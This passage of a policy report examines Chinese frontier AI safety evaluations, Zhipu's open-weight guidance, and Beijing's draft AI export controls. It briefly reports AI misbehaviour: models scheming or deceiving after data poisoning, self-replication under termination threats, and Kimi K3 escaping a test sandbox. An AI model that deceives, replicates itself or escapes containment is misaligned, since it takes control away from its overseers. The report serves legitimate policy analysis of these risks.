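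For the first test, the researchers narrowed this to an attacker with some knowledge who uses the model to exploit known vulnerabilities. They took forty professional-level puzzles from CyBench, a public benchmark. In each puzzle, the model controls a computer with ordinary security tools and must find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", on a target system in an isolated environment. A second test examined whether a model could analyse a vulnerability and develop a working attack without human help.

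None of the 18 models crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, so all were in the green zone for this risk and their developers could deploy them with routine monitoring. If one had crossed the line, its developer would have needed yellow-zone controls, such as checking customers' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where people use the model. If a model crosses the red line, its developer should not deploy it before reducing the risk.

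Using test scores to place a model in a zone takes judgement. A yellow line describes a real-world threat, and there is no obvious number of solved benchmark puzzles that shows a model has reached that line.

Shanghai AI Lab also calculated a general capability score, but it can't serve as a threshold because it depends on which models are tested. The lab rescales each benchmark so that the weakest model tested gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. On a test of graduate-level science, the lowest result was 25.2 and the highest 77.8, so DeepSeek-R1's 69.7 becomes (69.7 − 25.2) / (77.8 − 25.2), or about 0.85. General benchmarks make up half of the final score, and benchmarks specific to the risk area the other half. If the researchers added a stronger model, the other models' scores would tend to fall, although those models would be no safer.

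### What the tests found

The July 2025 tests covered eight Chinese models, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, and ten models from American and French developers. None of the models came from Zhipu or any other developer known to be on the Entity List.

The latest round is version 1.5 of the technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated in February 2026. It covers 13 newer models, including Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Seven others came from Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, Chinese companies not known to be on the Entity List. The report did not cover a DeepSeek model this time, and neither round included one from Huawei, SenseTime or iFlytek.

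| Risk area | July 2025, 18 models | February 2026, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None crossed the yellow line | Solved easy and medium puzzles quickly, but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex analysis |
| Biological and chemical | Most could be in the yellow zone; the researchers couldn't rule it out | No new tests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in the yellow zone | Reasoning models much more persuasive than the previous generation |
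| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Making 1–5 per cent of the training data misleading was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None crossed the yellow line | Agents picked up unsafe habits from their own memories and tools; written safety reminders gave only superficial protection |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New scenario in which an agent faces repeated threats of termination |
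| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned | No new tests |

The biggest gap is in biology and chemistry. In 2025 the researchers wrote that they needed detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before they could say more, but this area was one of two that the February update did not revisit.

The persuasion results also need careful reading, because the February tests measured whether one model could change another model's opinion. This is much cheaper than recruiting people but may not predict how people would react. The researchers also trained models to resist such persuasion, which reduced the shifts in opinion by up to 62.36 per cent without harming the models' general abilities.

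Liu and colleagues present their headline findings for the models as a group, so the findings do not show whether GLM-4.7 was safer than competing models from unlisted firms. As with CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, the model's inclusion is not evidence that Zhipu cooperated.

The results are also old by the standards of the field. The evaluation period ended on 31 January 2026, more than four months before Zhipu released GLM-5.2. In August 2026 Concordia AI announced that risk indices on its separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. That threshold is not necessarily one of the framework's red lines, but the announcement is a good reason not to rely on the 2025 green result for cyberattacks.

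Even so, Elmgren and colleagues considered the 2025 work a significant step forward for China, which had previously done little on dangers such as strategic deception. They noted that the laboratory had used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the results as a sign that Chinese testing was converging with British and American testing. Inspect is openly available, so a laboratory on the Entity List could probably use it too.

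### Zhipu and the open-weight companion

The companion document lists five contributors from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu. It starts from the premise that most of the main framework's yellow-zone controls stop working once people have downloaded a model's weights, because those controls depend on the developer running the service.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The developer should judge the model by what a well-resourced group could make it do with further training, rather than by how the original behaves. Safeguards added after training are often easy to remove, so Tse and colleagues recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences. A model that never learned this material is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse, though a user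 can still supply the missing information.

The companion also adds a fourth factor to the threat analysis, society's ability to withstand harm. A model that could help design a pathogen is less dangerous if the companies that sell synthetic DNA screen every order. The threshold therefore depends on both the model and the society that receives it. This makes sense for a service offered in one country, but an open-weight model reaches every country, including those with the weakest defences. The companion does not specify which society's resilience should determine the threshold in that case.

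#### A stricter standard than Zhipu reported meeting

Some of these recommendations are stricter than the practice Zhipu had described a few months earlier. Tse and colleagues call testing under malicious fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release" and recommend outside audits for the most capable releases. In its survey answers that spring, Zhipu had reported neither independent testing before release nor fine-tuning tests for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks.

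Zhipu may have improved its practice in between. The companion's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu held back in August 2026 until it had finished its safety evaluations. This showed restraint, since Zhipu lost time in a fast market. But Tse and colleagues do not say which zone the model was in or what result would have stopped Zhipu from publishing the weights, and their source is Zhipu's statement on X.

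The recommendations also give Zhipu considerable discretion. A developer should do the most testing when its model exceeds the best closed models, follow standard procedures when it matches them, and do only lighter checks when it is well below them. This rests on the familiar argument that a model adds little danger if stronger closed models already exist. Zhipu could make that argument for most of its releases so far. The companion acknowledges that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even if each one looks acceptable, so it recommends that developers periodically review the threshold.

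The paper leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because it finds no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and it promises to add it if such evidence appears. This reading of the evidence is defensible, but it is convenient for a company that plans to pursue fully self-training models and could not shut down downloaded copies of them.

#### Foreign involvement

Foreign researchers had some input into the companion. It thanks participants in a workshop in Paris and another in Shanghai that Concordia AI ran with FAR.AI, an American safety research non-profit. It also thanks Stephen Casper for his feedback and repeatedly cites his research on open-weight risks.

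So Zhipu's listing did not stop foreign experts from contributing to a document that bears the company's name. It is unclear how much contact they had with Zhipu, because Concordia AI hosted the workshops and may have collected the comments. Experts who would hesitate to advise a listed company might still be willing to advise Concordia AI.

### No company is known to be bound by it

Neither the original framework nor the companion appears to bind any developer. The companion consists of recommendations and open questions, and includes no promise by Zhipu to apply the recommendations to GLM models. It names no one at Zhipu to decide a model's zone and sets no date for the company to start using the procedure.

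The Shanghai framework covers the parts of the Seoul Commitments that Chinese developers have most obviously neglected. It sets thresholds, explains how threats could lead to them, and calls for development or deployment to stop at the red line. But under the Seoul Commitments, each company is supposed to do this for its own models, make someone responsible and report on its progress, and a general framework can't do that on a company's behalf.

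Two outside evaluators did not treat the framework as a Chinese company's own. In November 2025, four months after it appeared, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the safety frameworks of eight developers. It listed a document for each of the five American companies but none for Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. METR's list had no Chinese entry either. The comparison and the list both predate the companion, which Zhipu helped to write, so they don't show how either organisation would classify it.

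The one claim that international AI safety institutions have adopted the technical report (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) appears on a Tsinghua University web page, which does not name the institutions. Even if the claim is true, an institute using a testing method is very different from a company agreeing not to release a model.

### Could companies use it as a template?

METR, an outside organisation, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and the first developer tried one out that September. A Chinese company could similarly take the zones and red lines from the Shanghai framework, add its own tests and name the people in charge. This would be much less work than starting from nothing, which matters for start-ups such as MiniMax and 01.AI if they have few safety staff.

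The framework's Chinese origin might also help, since following a state-backed laboratory gives a company more political cover than signing commitments announced by Britain and South Korea. China's standards bodies are moving in a similar direction. According to Tse and colleagues, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants open-source developers to disclose risks and specify prohibited uses. A company that adopted the framework now might find later rules easier to meet.

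A template would still leave the hardest decisions to the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that company frameworks differ in where they set thresholds, how much margin they leave before them, how often they test and what they do once a model crosses one. The companion recommends a "holistic judgment" of its four factors, without a separate test for each. That may be realistic given how uncertain the risks are, but it would be hard for an outsider to show that a company has crossed its own line.

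The more serious objection is that a company can point to the framework as proof of responsibility without changing anything. The 2025 results show how this could happen. Most of the 18 models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and only five of the 18 were closed, so at least five open-weight models must have been in that zone. By the companion's later standard, they should have had a staged or restricted release, but anyone could already download them. Their developers had broken no promise, because they had never adopted the framework, and the finding did not oblige them to treat their next model differently.

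This objection applies more strongly to Zhipu than to the others, because Zhipu helped write the rules for open-weight models and had promised in Seoul to publish its own. But its involvement also makes the problem easier to fix. For its next release, Zhipu could publish the model's zone for each risk, the tests used to assign those zones, and the result that would have led it to withhold the weights.

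## Beijing's proposed AI export controls and the models of autumn 2026

The Shanghai framework is voluntary, but the Ministry of Commerce's export rules are binding on Chinese developers. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. By 17 November, several leading Chinese developers had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. If the draft caused this, Chinese developers may respond more readily to their own government than to the US Entity List or voluntary pledges.

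### What the draft would ban or license

The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The announcement also covers 17 technologies in biomedicine and solar power.

The ban that matters most for AI safety covers technology for cyberattacks. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), it would cover AI that generates malicious code, adapts it to get past defences and produces variants that security software fails to detect. The ban would apply only to technology that meets set performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, also lists self-replication and escaping from sandboxes (isolated test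 environments) as covered abilities.

Escape and self-replication are standard examples of loss of control, a danger that the Chinese Commitments barely mention. The Ministry of Commerce said that one of its aims was to keep AI under human control, in a statement reproduced by the technology news site ITHome (2026).

Most of the other bans would protect Chinese secrets. They cover, for example, models trained on "core data" (data that could seriously threaten political security or the economy if leaked) and advanced agents for military or core government systems. None of the AI entries addresses help with making biological weapons. The biomedical part of the draft would ban the export of genetic techniques that give pathogens new abilities, but apparently not the export of an AI model that explains those techniques.

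Exporters would need a licence for AI that finds software vulnerabilities, which both defenders and attackers can use. They would also need one for capable agents, some chip designs and the technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. The entry for leading models, which covers their weights, source code, architecture and training methods, would probably affect developers most.

#### Which models would need a licence

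A model falls under that entry if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), Colville, and both law firms all read these criteria as alternatives.

A Bloomberg report from the day of the announcement, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), combined the criteria differently. It described the controls as covering models that were trained on "important data" and also have either two trillion parameters or a top-ten place. Important data is information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy or public safety. On this reading, a developer that trained a huge model only on public web pages would need no licence.

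The more detailed accounts contradict this. The draft has a separate entry for training data, which exempts models that used very little important data and meet some other conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a model exempt under this entry can still need a licence because of its size or ability.

No Chinese model released so far meets the compute criterion. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the limit. Four models meet the parameter criterion, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

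The two criteria give such different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters at a time, which saves computing power. Going by its name, another of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment. Training would therefore reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations after about 175 trillion tokens (10²⁶ / (6 × 95 billion)). If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

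Zhipu had no model above two trillion parameters in October, so its models would need a licence only if they met the top-ten criterion. That criterion is vague. It counts overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, training efficiency and safety performance, so a developer could in theory need a licence because evaluators had rated its model unusually safe. The draft does not name the ranking bodies.

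### Registration and open-source releases

Only the registration requirement is in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license its use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

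The Chinese government can enforce such rules. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal.

The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. The ministry promises "automatic" licences for new open releases of restricted technology, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. These licences would let exports go ahead almost as soon as the exporter reports them. BIS took 13 months to make a similar exemption for standards work with Huawei.

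It is unclear how long these licences would take. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports, and that an automatic licence for imported goods usually takes ten working days. He expects the ministries mainly to monitor open releases, but warns that they could later use the licences to delay or block such releases.

The promise also covers only restricted technology. A developer could not publish the weights of a model covered by the cyber ban unless they were already public. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model without a licence through an app or online service, since the technology would stay in China.

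The draft could hinder outside safety testing. A developer that gave a foreign laboratory the weights of an unreleased leading model would be exporting restricted technology, although the work might qualify for an automatic licence as joint research. Chinese developers could then face a legal obstacle at home similar to the one the Entity List creates for their American partners.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue since. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. More rules may follow, as China's top economic planning body said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, according to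 the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson.

### What four developers did

Ding and Anderson reported on 17 November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models and improved their defensive abilities. They also described the precautions Zhipu took before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

| Developer | Precaution | Date | Safety commitments signed | US lists at the time |
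|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations of vulnerabilities before releasing the weights | August 2026 | Seoul and Chinese | Entity List |
| Alibaba | Reduced offensive abilities; kept back the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model | By mid-November 2026 | Chinese | Pentagon list |
| Tencent | Reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before release | November 2026 | Chinese | Pentagon list |
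| Moonshot | Reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | By mid-November 2026 | None known | None known |

Tse and colleagues recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data of open-weight models. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that filtering out cyberattack material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. Ding and Anderson give no test scores from before and after the changes, so it is hard to judge how much less useful the new models are to an attacker.

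Zhipu reduced the danger differently, by telling organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems so that they had a chance to fix them before attackers could download GLM-5.3. This fits its founder Tang Jie's argument that openness makes AI more secure. But the warnings help only with flaws already found. Anyone with the weights can now search software that Zhipu never checked, and many organisations need longer than the two weeks Zhipu's review lasted to install fixes.

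### What the dates can show

Zhipu's review came about two months before the draft, so the draft can't have prompted it, but earlier signals from the government might have. Reuters reported talks between officials and developers in July. The Ministry of Commerce said in October that it had heard the main companies' views before publishing the draft, though it did not name them or say when. If Zhipu was among them, it may have known by August that the government could soon block exports of models with strong cyber abilities.

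Tencent's timing fits the draft better, because it released Hy4 in the first half of November. A month is long enough to change a finished model's behaviour with extra training, but probably too short to filter a large model's training data and retrain it from scratch. If Tencent did that, it must have decided to well before October. The dates are less useful for Alibaba and Moonshot, since it isn't clear when either decided on its changes.

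The draft did not legally require developers to weaken their models. The ban was only a proposal, and the interim rules required registration at most. If the companies were responding to the draft, they acted before they were required to, as Chinese companies often do. Weakening a model would also make commercial sense, because the developer could still publish its weights if it fell below the cyber thresholds.

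The draft does not explain Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights nearly as well. Under the proposal, Alibaba could expect an automatic licence for an open release of a restricted model. ChinaTalk also points out that developers have a reason to release their work soon, because the final rules would not cover technology that was already public. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps models run more efficiently, four days after the announcement, though there is no evidence that the draft affected the timing.

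Alibaba did the opposite. It may have doubted that the licences would really be automatic, or its model may have been close to the threshold for the cyber ban. But if it wanted to charge for its best model, it also had an obvious reason not to give it away.

Companies may also have influenced the draft. If officials consulted developers over the summer, the draft may partly reflect precautions that some companies were already taking.

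### Misuse, money and the American example

Public reports of attacks gave developers another reason to act. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had also broken out of a test environment run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers concluded that Kimi K3 lacked cybersecurity controls, although it didn't try to attack other companies' websites.

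Moonshot therefore had its own embarrassment to respond to, and its next reported model had weaker offensive abilities. This explanation fits DeepSeek less well. Its model featured in the most serious report, but Ding and Anderson do not include it among the companies that reduced offensive abilities. DeepSeek may not have had a comparable new model ready.

American developers had set an example months before. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Zhipu's review of GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners looks like a shorter version of this approach, except that Zhipu then released the weights to everyone. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also reported that their models had attacked outside organisations, which gave every developer with a similar model reason to worry. Unlike the October draft, the American example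 came early enough to have influenced all four Chinese companies.

Commercial interest probably matters too. The Straits Times reports that Zhipu offers its models through American cloud services such as Amazon Web Services, despite being on the Entity List. A company that sells to foreign businesses does not want a reputation for helping hackers. But weaker offensive abilities also make a model less useful to legitimate security researchers, so commercial interest explains Alibaba's decision to withhold weights more easily than it explains the reductions in offensive abilities.

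US listing doesn't explain the pattern well. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for 19 months by August, Alibaba and Tencent were on the Pentagon's list, and Moonshot was on no known US list, yet all four took precautions against cyberattacks within a few months of each other. Pressure from Beijing is a more plausible explanation, especially for Tencent, because the government can punish a company and the proposed ban covers the kind of ability that Tencent reduced. But the Chinese government, the hackers and the American developers all gave companies reasons for caution in the same months, so the timing doesn't show how much each one mattered.

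### Comparison with the Seoul promise

Like the Seoul Commitments, the proposed cyber ban sets a level of danger above which a developer must hold a model back. The ban would be stricter because officials would choose the level and enforce it.

But the ban would apply only to exports, so a company could still develop a model with dangerous cyber abilities and sell it inside China. The Seoul promise rules out both developing and selling such a model if the company can't contain the risks. Charles Li, chief analyst at the cybersecurity organisation TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly views these abilities as "strategic assets". If he is right, the government wants to control who gets them, and would not necessarily want developers to remove them from models for Chinese use.

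Of the four developers, only Zhipu had made the Seoul promise. Its review of GLM-5.3 was consistent with that promise because it delayed a release to reduce a severe risk. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu was prepared to withhold the weights permanently. Alibaba did withhold weights, but it is not known to have given safety as the reason.

None of the four is known to have cited a voluntary commitment when it made these changes. This is weak evidence about their motives, since companies rarely explain every decision in public. Ding and Anderson also quote only one person from any of them, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, formerly of OpenAI. At an event in Hong Kong in November, he said that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

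His concern is close to the reasoning behind the Seoul Commitments, although Tencent never signed them. Neither did Alibaba or Moonshot, so a developer can evidently reduce a model's dangerous ability without having signed. The reductions reported so far concern only cyberattacks, and there is no sign yet that any of the three has done the same for biology.
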